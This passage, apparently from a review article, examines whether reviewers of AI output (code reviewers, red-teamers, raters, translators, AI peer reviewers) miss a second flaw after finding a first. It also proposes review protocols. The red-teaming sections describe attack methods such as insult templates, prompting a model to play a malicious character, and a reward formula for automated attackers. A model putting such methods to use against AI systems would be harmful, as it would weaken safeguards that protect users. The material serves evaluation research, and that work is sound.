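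Recent studies have measured other things, such as which review tools developers prefer. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that displayed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred to start with the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. We can infer from this what they found convenient, but not how many flaws they missed. If starting with an AI review does narrow the search, developers may prefer the approach that makes them overlook more flaws.

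Another study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), covers 2,636 sessions in which students worked with AI-written code, some of it with planted bugs. The students received feedback along with the bugs, and the researchers studied how they responded and repaired the code. This differs from an ordinary review, in which nobody tells the reviewer that there is something to fix.

Reviewers' attention can also shift for reasons unrelated to AI. According to *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026), reviewers paid more attention to the main code and less to the tests after projects adopted GitHub's system of automatic checks. Someone who only compares reviews from before and after a company adopts an AI tool could mistake an older change like this for an effect of the AI.

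*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment, came closest to the conditions needed to study second flaws. In it, 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-written and swapped the labels between participants. Participants spent longer looking at the same code when it had the AI label, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. The distance their eyes jumped between pauses barely changed, which the researchers take as a sign that participants were no more thorough.

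Khojah and colleagues planted several faults in the files to make the task realistic, but did not measure how many the participants found. The extra time may have helped participants find more faults, or they may have spent it reading the label and the accompanying prompt. Repeating the experiment and recording when participants found each fault could show where they looked next and which faults they missed.

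## Red-teamers, raters and checkers of AI-written text

There appears to be no published matched test of satisfaction of search in red-teamers, raters or people who check AI-written text. Biro's experiment, in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages, did not include such a test.

The indirect evidence comes from accounts of red-teaming, from a study in which translators checked machine translations twice, and from tests of AI systems that review scientific papers.

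### Red-teaming as a search

Researchers can't calculate a red-teamer's hit rate as they can for someone looking for two Ts on a screen, because nobody knows how many of all the possible prompts would make the model misbehave. One success also makes others easy to find. If a model insults one group of people when asked in a certain way, the red-teamer can name another group and will probably succeed again. This raises the count of successes, but the developer learns little after the first few.

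A red-teamer can therefore stop looking for new weaknesses while still working hard. Some repetition is useful because it shows the developer how far a weakness extends, but it leaves less time for other kinds of attack.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant "behave badly". Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term starting with a certain letter for some group, then changing the letter and the group. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks, so a few people's habits shaped most of the collection.

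The collection also had gaps. When Anthropic's researchers informally tested the models themselves, one model produced offensive text when asked to play a malicious character. None of the crowdworkers' attacks used this method, and the researchers saw no attempts to make the models write harmful code.

This doesn't show that the workers stuck to one kind of attack because it had worked. Anthropic paid most of them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not the attacks worked, so reusing a template saved time either way. The workers rated each attack's success from 0 to 4, so if the records preserve the order of the attacks, researchers could check whether people repeated themselves more after a success than after a failure. The published account doesn't include this comparison.

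A developer could test the effect of a first success more directly by training two versions of a model with the same well-hidden weakness and adding an obvious weakness to one of them. If finding the obvious weakness makes people search less, fewer red-teamers should find the hidden one in that version, given the same amount of time.

### Telling red-teamers where to look

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) write in *STAR* that red-teamers with open-ended instructions tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. In their own study, 225 red-teamers instead followed randomly generated instructions in 8,360 conversations with a Google model. The instructions set the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what sort of user to imitate and, in some cases, which demographic group to target. The red-teamers chose the topic but had to commit to it before they started.

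Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of these and other conversations into 20 themes. They judged from a map of the results that their method covered the area more evenly than earlier exercises, but their counts don't clearly support this. The three most common themes make up 56% of the STAR conversations and 52% of Anthropic's. STAR's were mostly about gender, race and medicine, as the instructions required, while Anthropic's were mostly about crime, other malicious acts and explicit stories. The instructions seem to have changed which themes were common more than they increased variety. These counts are only a rough measure of variety, though, because one theme can include many different attacks.

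Red-teaming instructions vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used people. Some instructions covered any bad behaviour, while others named a single area of risk. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. A report that lists only one kind of failure may reflect what the red-teamers were asked to find rather than a tendency to repeat their first success.

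They also ran 22,500 attacks with an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded more often when the description of the risk was very broad or very specific than when it was in between. The result measures how often attacks worked, not how many different weaknesses they exposed, and people may respond to instructions differently from an AI.

### Pay for each find or for variety

Red-teamers who are paid for each success have a strong reason to keep using variations on an attack that worked. Suppose a variation takes one minute and works 80% of the time, while a new kind of attack takes 20 minutes and works 25% of the time. Variations then produce 0.8 successes per minute and new attacks 0.0125. To make the two equally profitable, the developer would have to pay 64 times as much for a success with a new kind of attack as for one with a variation.

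Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), had a similar problem with software that classified web pages as hate speech or harmless. They paid people up to 50 cents for each page the software got wrong. They mainly wanted hateful pages the software had classified as harmless, but people sent in harmless pages it had flagged as hateful, because these were much easier to find.

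The researchers responded by splitting the task into two, one for each kind of mistake. They also made the bonus larger when the software was more confident in its wrong answer. With this final design, the software had misclassified 27% of the pages submitted for the hate-speech task, compared with 9% of the pages that people checked in a conventional sample. About a quarter of the mistakes were harmful pages that the software had classified as harmless with complete confidence.

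That comparison is between a contest and ordinary sampling, not between two ways of paying. Attenberg and colleagues changed the task and then the bonus, without a control group, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. Still, the submissions from before these changes show that people paid per find can concentrate on easy finds and neglect the important ones.

Paying people for each successful attack doesn't have to reward repeating the same one, if the developer blocks each attack soon after someone reports it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an exercise in which contractors receive a flat wage and a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, while outside participants earn money only when the model fulfils a harmful request. They have to keep succeeding as the developer bans accounts and repairs weaknesses, so an old attack eventually stops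 earning them money. The example also accounts for the possibility that red-teamers get bored and stop looking for new attacks. The paper only proposes this exercise and doesn't report how people behaved.

Automated red-teaming offers a model of paying for variety directly. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an AI attacker makes a series of attempts. After the first, its reward is:

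reward = success × difference from earlier attacks × length score

Because the terms are multiplied, a new attack that fails scores low, and so does a successful copy of an old one. The length score penalises long attacks because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look different just by padding them with arbitrary text. People could also make an old attack look new by rewording it, so somebody would have to judge which successes were really new.

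In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet applied incentives of this kind to human red-teaming of generative AI. No experiment since then seems to have compared paying human red-teamers for each flaw they find with paying them for the variety of flaws they find.

### One verdict for several flaws

Raters who give an overall score or choose between two answers may notice several flaws without recording them. Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant how to get a refund. Both answers invent a 60-day deadline, and one also gets the customer's name wrong. A rater who prefers the answer with the right name has chosen correctly, but the data doesn't record that the deadline is false, and the answer marked as better includes it.

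Suppose a rater compares two answers, one of which gets a name wrong and also invents a deadline. If the rater rejects that answer for the wrong name, they would make the same choice whether or not they noticed the false deadline. As with stop-at-first-error labelling, the record doesn't show whether they missed the second flaw or had no way to report it. A developer with many comparisons may still learn about false deadlines from pairs of answers that differ only in the deadline, if raters notice it there.

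In Anthropic's exercise, the red-teamer chose the more harmful of two replies after each exchange, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 4 at the end. For a sample of 1,000 conversations, three other people also gave scores and chose up to two labels from a list of 20 topics. With only two labels, a reviewer couldn't record every kind of harm in a conversation that contained three, however carefully they read it.

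The reviewers' scores agreed only weakly, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An overall score doesn't show whether two reviewers disagreed because they noticed different flaws or because they judged the same flaw differently. To study missed flaws, researchers need reviewers to mark each flaw separately, as professional translators already do when they assess machine translations.

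### A second pass over machine translations

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators check news translations, nearly all produced by machine. In the MQM method (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a translator marks every error and records its type and severity. Later, the translators received texts that already had marks, which they could delete, change or add to. They didn't know whether the marks were their own, another translator's or a machine's.

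When translators rechecked texts that showed their own earlier marks, they marked 30 more errors for every 100 they had marked before in Chinese–English translations, and 41 more in English–German. They removed about 10 or 11 of every 100 earlier marks. The table shows the estimated number of errors marked at the end for every 100 that a translator working from scratch would mark.

| Marks at the start | Chinese–English | English–German |
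|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| The translator's own | 119 | 131 |
| Another translator's | 134 | 134 |
| An automatic system's | about 91 | about 103 |

In their first pass, the translators found 75% of the Chinese–English errors and 69% of the English–German errors on their own final lists. The true shares may be lower if those lists were incomplete, since two different translators together marked even more errors. But people disagree about what counts as an error, so some of the extra marks may reflect a stricter standard rather than errors the first translator missed.

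This is good evidence that reviewers miss errors in one careful pass, even when they are professionals whose job is to mark every error. It doesn't show that finding some errors made them miss others. Some of the new marks may be in sentences where they had found nothing the first time. The second pass also gave them more time, and they no longer had to stop and describe the errors they had already marked.

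Machine translations would suit a matched test. An editor could take two copies of a passage containing an obvious error and a subtle one, and repair only the obvious error in one copy. If translators found the subtle error more often in the repaired copy, the obvious error must have made them more likely to miss it.

Starting from an existing list can also introduce errors. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document for each language pair. Translators deleted 82% of them and left 13% unchanged in the Chinese–English document, and deleted 71% and left 25% unchanged in the English–German one. One translator kept 79%, but most kept far fewer, so a few people account for a large part of the false marks that remained.

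### Lists made with an AI critic

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in AI-written code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. AI critics have improved since then, but a person and a critic together can still leave flaws out of their review.

The machine translation study used two automatic systems based on older models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which found far fewer errors than people did. Translators who started from these systems' marks marked another 174 to 202 errors for every 100 already there. In total, they marked about as many errors as translators working from scratch, so the existing marks did not stop them from searching elsewhere. The marks also improved the lists, which agreed better with the lists that people had checked twice and took slightly less time to make.

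This is more encouraging than Tufano's experiment with human-written code, in which developers who started from a GPT-4 review concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Perhaps the translators searched more widely because marking every error was their usual job, or because the automatic lists were too short to look complete. The translators also worked with short passages, which are easier to check in full than a 500-line program.

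*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms by human and AI reviewers of 82 human-written scientific papers. Forty-five scientists judged 2,960 criticisms. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI's points had no counterpart in the human reviews.

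These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a person and an AI would find together. If all the problems were equally easy to notice and reviewers found them independently, the share of one reviewer's points that another also raised would equal the second reviewer's hit rate. The combined hit rate would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.258) × (1 − 0.271) = 46%

So the combined list would leave out about half of the problems. The real share could be larger, because obvious problems are more likely to appear in both reviews, which makes each reviewer look more thorough. But the AI could list only five points per paper and might have found more otherwise. Some omissions also aren't really misses, because reviewers leave out points they consider unimportant. A second AI reviewer would probably add less than a second person, because the AI systems repeated one another's points far more than people did.

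A long list of errors from an AI may still be incomplete, because its length can depend on the number the prompt suggests. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) includes a passage in which GPT-4o reported one language error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt suggested six, it reported six, and the additions were trivial or not errors. In another case, a Claude model reported 11 errors without a suggested number but only two when the prompt suggested two. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

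In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), having an AI repeat a review within the same session didn't improve error detection overall either. The paper suggests that the AI may have shifted its attention from one kind of error to another, but the study didn't track individual errors to check this.

An AI tool can also help reviewers by directing their attention within a text. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, people often relied on wrong answers from an AI search tool, but colour-coded highlighting helped them notice errors and make better decisions. The experiment measured how accurate their decisions were, not how many errors they found in each answer, so highlighting could have improved decisions without helping anyone find a second flaw.

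### Errors beside other errors

AI reviewers don't necessarily have the same weaknesses as people. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) reports that Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the correct count in 96.7% and 99.3% of images with one to four Ts among Ls. They did not tend to miss later targets, but the task was so easy for them that any such tendency would have been hard to detect.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested how well AI systems find errors in scientific papers. They planted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors in copies of 30 human-written papers, usually four to a copy. The best system for each field caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers.

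The audit then tested whether a blatant error drew attention away from the other errors in the same copy. Across all the systems, the detection rate was 45% when the worst of the other errors was blatant and 50% when it was clear. The difference of −4.9 percentage points was not reliable (95% interval −11.8 to +1.2). But the interval includes a loss of about 10 points, as large as the one in people who searched for faces in the forest.

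The rate was 47% when all the other errors were subtle, but this figure is based on very few cases. The researchers assigned severity levels at random, so only about one error in 27 would have appeared with three subtle ones.

The comparison also tests only whether the severity of the other errors mattered, not whether their presence did. If a clear error is just as distracting as a blatant one, both groups would suffer the same loss and the difference between them would be zero. To measure that loss, Zubeldia and colleagues would have needed copies with a single error, which would have meant 12 damaged copies of each paper instead of three. They decided that this would cost too much.

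## Which review protocols recover missed flaws

A review protocol can be designed to prevent misses, for example by dealing with an obvious flaw before the reviewer continues. It can also have another person or a tool look for flaws the reviewer missed. Researchers have tested preventive protocols mostly on X-rays and screens of letters, and extra readers on X-rays, scientific papers and software files. Very few tests of either approach used AI-written text.

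### Repairing the first flaw and coming back later

When a US airport security officer notices something suspicious in the X-ray of a bag, staff take the item out and scan the bag again. *A Little Bit of History Repeating* (Cain, Biggs and colleagues, 2014) tested a version of this procedure in seven experiments where people searched for Ts hidden among similar shapes. When a person clicked on a T, the search ended and the screen came back without that T. This repeated until the person answered that no Ts were left.

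The screen came back after half a second in the first experiment and three to five screens later in the other six. The table shows how often people found a faint T when it was alone and when they had already found a dark one.

| When the screen came back | Faint T alone | Faint T after a dark one |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 59.6% | 50.4% |
| Later | 66.3% | 61.3% |
| Later, with a different photograph behind each screen | 57.4% | 60.5% |
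| Later, with photographs, and people knew screens would return | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| Later, with photographs and a coloured border on returning screens | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Later, first experiment with airport security officers | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| Later, second experiment with airport security officers | 64.9% | 65.7% |

Only the 9-point loss in the first row is statistically significant. Across the six experiments with a delay, the average difference is less than a tenth of a point. Coloured borders made it obvious which screens were returning, so people can benefit from seeing a screen again even when they know it isn't new.

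Cain and colleagues think that the searches in between clear the found T from working memory. In an earlier study, Cain and Mitroff removed the first target as soon as it was found, which reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

However, the benefit of waiting is probably smaller than 9 points. The researchers counted only the screens on which people found the dark T first, which can produce a false loss when people continue the same search. It shouldn't do so when they start a new search later, because where they happened to look the first time no longer matters much. People found the faint T first on about 18% of the screens with both, and Becker's formula uses that figure to give an expected rate of roughly 55% when the screen returns at once. About half of the 9-point loss may therefore be false. Most of the experiments also had only 12 participants.

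For the invoice patch, the reviewer would report the missing invoice, have the agent repair the list, work on something else, and then read the whole patch again. The agent may need only minutes for the repair, but the reviewer might need another half hour to reread the patch. To follow the experiment exactly, the reviewer would have to reread it after every flaw. It would take less time to report all the obvious flaws in one reading and look for subtle ones in a second.

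It's also unclear how long the reviewer should wait. In the experiments, a delay of a minute or less was enough, because nobody could spend more than 15 seconds on a screen. But a reviewer who has decided that the agent is bad at handling dates may still believe it the next morning.

### Checklists for X-rays

Tuddenham first suggested that satisfied radiologists stop searching. According to Adamo and colleagues, he wanted them to prevent this by searching in a fixed pattern, such as from left to right, and by practising with an automatic scanning device. A checklist is a looser version of the same idea. It should help people who stop too early or look only for more of what they have found, because it lists places they might have skipped.

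Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, gave a checklist to 20 radiologists, who read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The nodule did not make them less accurate at detecting other abnormalities. But their accuracy was poor overall, with an average ROC area of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for another group that had read the same X-rays while describing their search aloud.

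Berbaum and colleagues therefore advised against the checklist, even though they found no satisfaction of search when readers used it. A protocol isn't much use if it removes the difference between two conditions by making people do badly in both. We can't tell whether the checklist did this, because neither group read the X-rays in the ordinary way.

AuntMinnie's *A checklist* reports that 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. The half who would consider using one were less accurate than the others (0.64 compared with 0.71) and lost more accuracy when the nodule was present. Perhaps the weaker readers felt they needed more help.

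Radiologists had to look away from the image to use the first checklist. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, tested a spoken one with 20 radiologists and 64 chest X-rays. A nodule on the X-ray still made the radiologists much more reluctant to report other abnormalities (p < 0.001).

A checklist covers where to look, but not how sure reviewers should be before they report something. If a code reviewer notices a missing access check but doesn't report it because another part of the program might handle it, a reminder to look at access control won't help. A separate place for doubtful points might help more by making a report feel less like an accusation.

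### Thinking aloud

In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), twenty observers read chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, saying aloud which areas and suspicious features they were considering. Their ROC area for the other abnormalities did not fall when the nodule was present. A smaller effect did appear when the researchers looked at abnormalities that an observer had missed in one version of an X-ray but not in the other.

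Speaking let the observers search in their own order, while the checklist imposed one. Speaking may also have made them more deliberate. But all 20 observers spoke, so the evidence that speaking helped comes from comparing them with silent readers in earlier experiments.

A code reviewer could similarly explain each function aloud in a sentence. A reviewer who says "this fetches the invoice whose number is in the address" may wonder whose invoice it is. Explaining every function slows the review and may annoy colleagues in a shared office. No published study appears to have tested whether it helps code reviewers find a second flaw.

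### A separate pass for security

Reviewers can also read the code once for ordinary bugs and once for security. This should help a reviewer who has become absorbed in one kind of flaw, or who wasn't thinking about security.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested a security-only pass on human-written code. They asked 150 people, mostly professional software engineers, to review a 160-line Java change that registers new website users. The change had two planted security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and password to a log file if the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

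| Instructions | Found the leak to the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 questions chosen for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A short instruction made a large difference, but the checklists added no significant improvement, although both included questions that pointed to the two flaws. Many people who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it. One had considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice, a mistake that a reminder to check the method can't correct.

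Braz and colleagues also considered whether people in the first group had stopped after finding one flaw. Eight of them found one and none found both. The researchers repeated the analysis as if all eight had found both, and the instruction still had a significant benefit. With hit rates of 3% and 21%, we would expect hardly anyone to find both even if nobody stopped early.

The other three groups are more informative. Their results imply that 43 of the 73 people who found the MD5 flaw also found the leak (59%), compared with 11 of the 44 who missed the MD5 flaw (25%). This correlation doesn't rule out satisfaction of search, because people who know more about security are likely to find both flaws.

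Both planted flaws were security flaws, so the experiment can't show which ordinary bugs people missed while concentrating on security. A reviewer with the invoice patch would still need another pass to notice the missing invoice. The order of the passes may matter too. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which reviewers who read the tests before the main code found more flaws in the tests than those who read the tests last, and the same share of the flaws in the main code.

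Checklists for reviewing code in general have a mixed record. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment in which a checklist helped students find more problems and halved their false alarms, but they also cite several studies that found no significant difference. A strategy that also dictates the order of the checks may help reviewers with small changes but hinder them with large ones.

### Two people reading separately

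In a separate review, two people read the same patch and write down their comments before seeing each other's. Neither person's comments can then narrow the other's search, the way the AI review seemed to narrow reviewers' searches in Tufano's experiment. The second person may also find flaws that the first missed, whatever the reason.

A second reader doesn't make the first flaw less distracting, however. Suppose again that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding the security hole when the invoice list works and a 48% chance when it is broken. If they miss the hole independently, the chance that at least one of two reviewers finds it is:

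list works: 1 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 84%

list broken: 1 − 0.52 × 0.52 = 73%

The second reviewer greatly improves the chance of finding the hole, but the broken list still costs 11 points, nearly as much as the 12 it costs one reviewer. If the agent repairs the list before the second person starts, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.52 × 0.40 = 79%

The team then has to wait for the repair, and the two reviewers are no longer reading the same version. The real figures would also be lower if neither reviewer knew much about security, because they would tend to miss the same flaws.

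Separate reading requires two full reviews. Spadini and colleagues found that a comment about one bug reminded developers to look for others like it, and separate reading delays that benefit. The two reviewers could still get it by exchanging comments at the end and then looking through the patch once more.

### Showing AI findings after the person has finished

An AI tool can take the place of the second person. If reviewers see its findings only after they finish their own search, the findings can't influence that search.

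In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader*, Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists and six other physicians look for lung nodules in 300 chest X-rays, reading each one without AI and then immediately again with it. With AI, they identified 83.5% of the 147 X-rays with nodules, up from 72.8% without it, or about 16 more X-rays. They correctly cleared 72.0% of the X-rays without nodules, about the same as before (71.1%).

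Some of the gain may have come from looking twice, since translators who rechecked their own marks without AI also marked many more errors. Robert and colleagues had no group that took a second look without AI, so we don't know how much the AI contributed. The readers may also have searched less carefully the first time if they expected its help. These percentages count an X-ray with several nodules only once, so they don't show whether the AI helped readers find a second nodule.

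AI can also check an X-ray even later, after the radiologist has signed the report. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used software to compare 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions with the radiologists' written reports. The software flagged abnormalities that seemed to be missing from the reports, and an outside radiologist then checked them.

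*Enhancing Chest Radiograph Interpretation* reports that the software flagged 21.1% of the X-rays and that the radiologist confirmed a clinically relevant miss in 0.1% of all the X-rays. That is about 5,300 flagged X-rays for roughly 25 confirmed misses, or around 200 checks per confirmed miss. In *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, a summary for the European Society of Radiology, Topff describes the number of flags as a problem to solve, but also sees an advantage in leaving the radiologist's own reading undisturbed.

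Whether 200 checks are worthwhile depends on how long they take. If each took a minute, finding one miss would take 200 minutes. That would be worthwhile for the software company in the earlier example, which spends 600 minutes dealing with a missed flaw, but not if most of the misses turn out to be trivial.

Nobody rechecked an X-ray if the radiologist and the software both overlooked an abnormality, so the 0.1% is not the share of X-rays on which radiologists missed something.

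### Pooling AI reviewers

Running several AI reviewers costs much less than hiring several people. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten human-written psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems, some of which were the same model with different settings. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93.

Using different systems helped more than rerunning the same one, as three runs of the same model found no more errors than one run. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

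If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Seven out of 100 errors got past all 11, so the systems clearly share weaknesses. A twelfth similar system would probably catch few of the omissions.

The best system cost about 30 cents per paper, but someone has to read the comments. The 11 systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. A reviewer judging hundreds of comments may well have little attention left to look for flaws the comments missed.

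Pooling reviewers helped far less with a different kind of text. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. People had raised 1,912 concerns about such files in 446 pull requests. Three AI reviewers individually raised 75, 62 and 25 of these concerns, and together they raised 132 (6.9%).

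Unlike planted errors, which have a definite answer, many of the concerns raised by human reviewers were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was needed, and some may be preferences rather than flaws. Where the outcome was known, though, the developers acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed. When a person and an AI had both reviewed a pull request with an AI-written instruction file, the person caught something the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases. For these files, at least, using several AI reviewers does not replace human review.

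### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two separate reviews also make it possible to estimate how many flaws both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of the next catch has a mark.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws in a large patch and reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. B found 6 of A's 12, which suggests that B finds about half of all flaws. B's 10 flaws should then be about half of the total:

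12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20 flaws

Together the reviewers know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about 4 remain.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed, but only if reviewer B is as likely to find a flaw that reviewer A missed as one that A found. Usually both reviewers find the easy flaws, which makes B look more thorough than B is and makes the estimate too low.

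The same counts could come from a patch with 30 flaws, 10 of them easy and 20 hard:

| | Easy flaws (10) | Hard flaws (20) | Total (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| B finds | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Both find, on average | 5.6 | 0.6 | about 6 |

The formula still gives 20. But 14 flaws remain instead of 4, and most of them are hard.

The study of instruction files shows how large this mistake can be, because the number of human concerns is known. The published totals imply that pairs of AI reviewers shared 33 concerns, counting a concern once for each pair that found it. Applying the formula to all three pairs at once gives:

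(75 × 62 + 75 × 25 + 62 × 25) ÷ 33 ≈ 245

The true number was 1,912, nearly eight times as large.

Satisfaction of search could make the estimate too low. If the missing invoice distracts both reviewers from the security hole, neither reports the hole, so it has no effect on the formula. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if A looks mainly for security problems and B for untidy code, since they will then find few of the same flaws. If B has seen A's comments, the overlap is no longer a good measure of how thorough B is.

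An estimate that 4 flaws remain is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but reviewers have little reason to stop just because the estimate is zero. If the reviewers found none of the same flaws, the estimate can't be calculated because the formula would require dividing by zero.

### Planting flaws to check the reviewers

A team can also measure its hit rate directly by planting flaws in a patch before the review. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 10 planted flaws, along with 12 genuine ones. If they find genuine flaws equally often, the number of genuine flaws is:

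12 ÷ 0.8 = 15

About 3 genuine flaws would remain, but ten planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate. With 8 of the 10 found, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the patch could have between 12 and 27 genuine flaws in total.

The planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as the genuine ones, because easy ones would make a team underestimate how many flaws its reviewers had missed. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them, and making them harder took several attempts.

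One solution is to calculate a separate hit rate for each kind of flaw. In Litvak's example, if reviewers catch only 10% of one kind, the true number would be ten times the number found. The calculation fails for kinds that nobody catches, like the seven omissions.

Planting has other drawbacks. Someone has to write the flaws and make sure none reaches customers. An obvious planted flaw could also distract the reviewer from a genuine one, causing the kind of miss the test is supposed to measure. Subtle planted flaws might do less harm, and a team could avoid the problem by planting flaws only in practice patches.

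A team could also use practice patches in a matched design to test its own reviewers for satisfaction of search. Few teams have the hundreds of reviews needed to detect a modest effect, but a company with many reviewers could collect them over time.

### Where researchers have tested each protocol

Most of these tests measured missed flaws in general. The last column shows which tests measured flaws that people missed in items where they had found, or could have found, another flaw.

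| Protocol | Tested on | Result | Measured the effect of another flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the first find and search again later | Images (letter screens) | No significant loss | Yes |
| Checklist | Images (X-rays) | Poor accuracy when silent; reluctance to report remained when spoken | Yes |
| Checklist | Human-written code | No clear benefit beyond an instruction to look for security problems | No |
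| Thinking aloud | Images (X-rays) | Smaller effect than in earlier experiments | Yes |
| Security-only pass | Human-written code | Many more security flaws found | No |
| Rechecking one's own marks | AI text (machine translations) | 30 to 41 more errors marked per 100 | No |
| Two people reading separately | Apparently not tested for second flaws | Unknown | No |
| AI findings shown after the person's own search | Images (X-rays) | More nodules found, with no control for the second look | No |
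| AI check of the finished report | Images (X-rays) | Some misses found, with about 200 checks for each | No |
| Pooling AI reviewers | Human-written papers | 93 of 100 planted errors caught, compared with 71 for the best system | No |
| Pooling AI reviewers | Instruction files, some of them AI-written | 6.9% of human concerns raised | No |
| Capture–recapture | Instruction files, using the published totals | Estimate about eight times too low | No |
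| Planted flaws to estimate what remains | Apparently not tested on AI output | Unknown | No |
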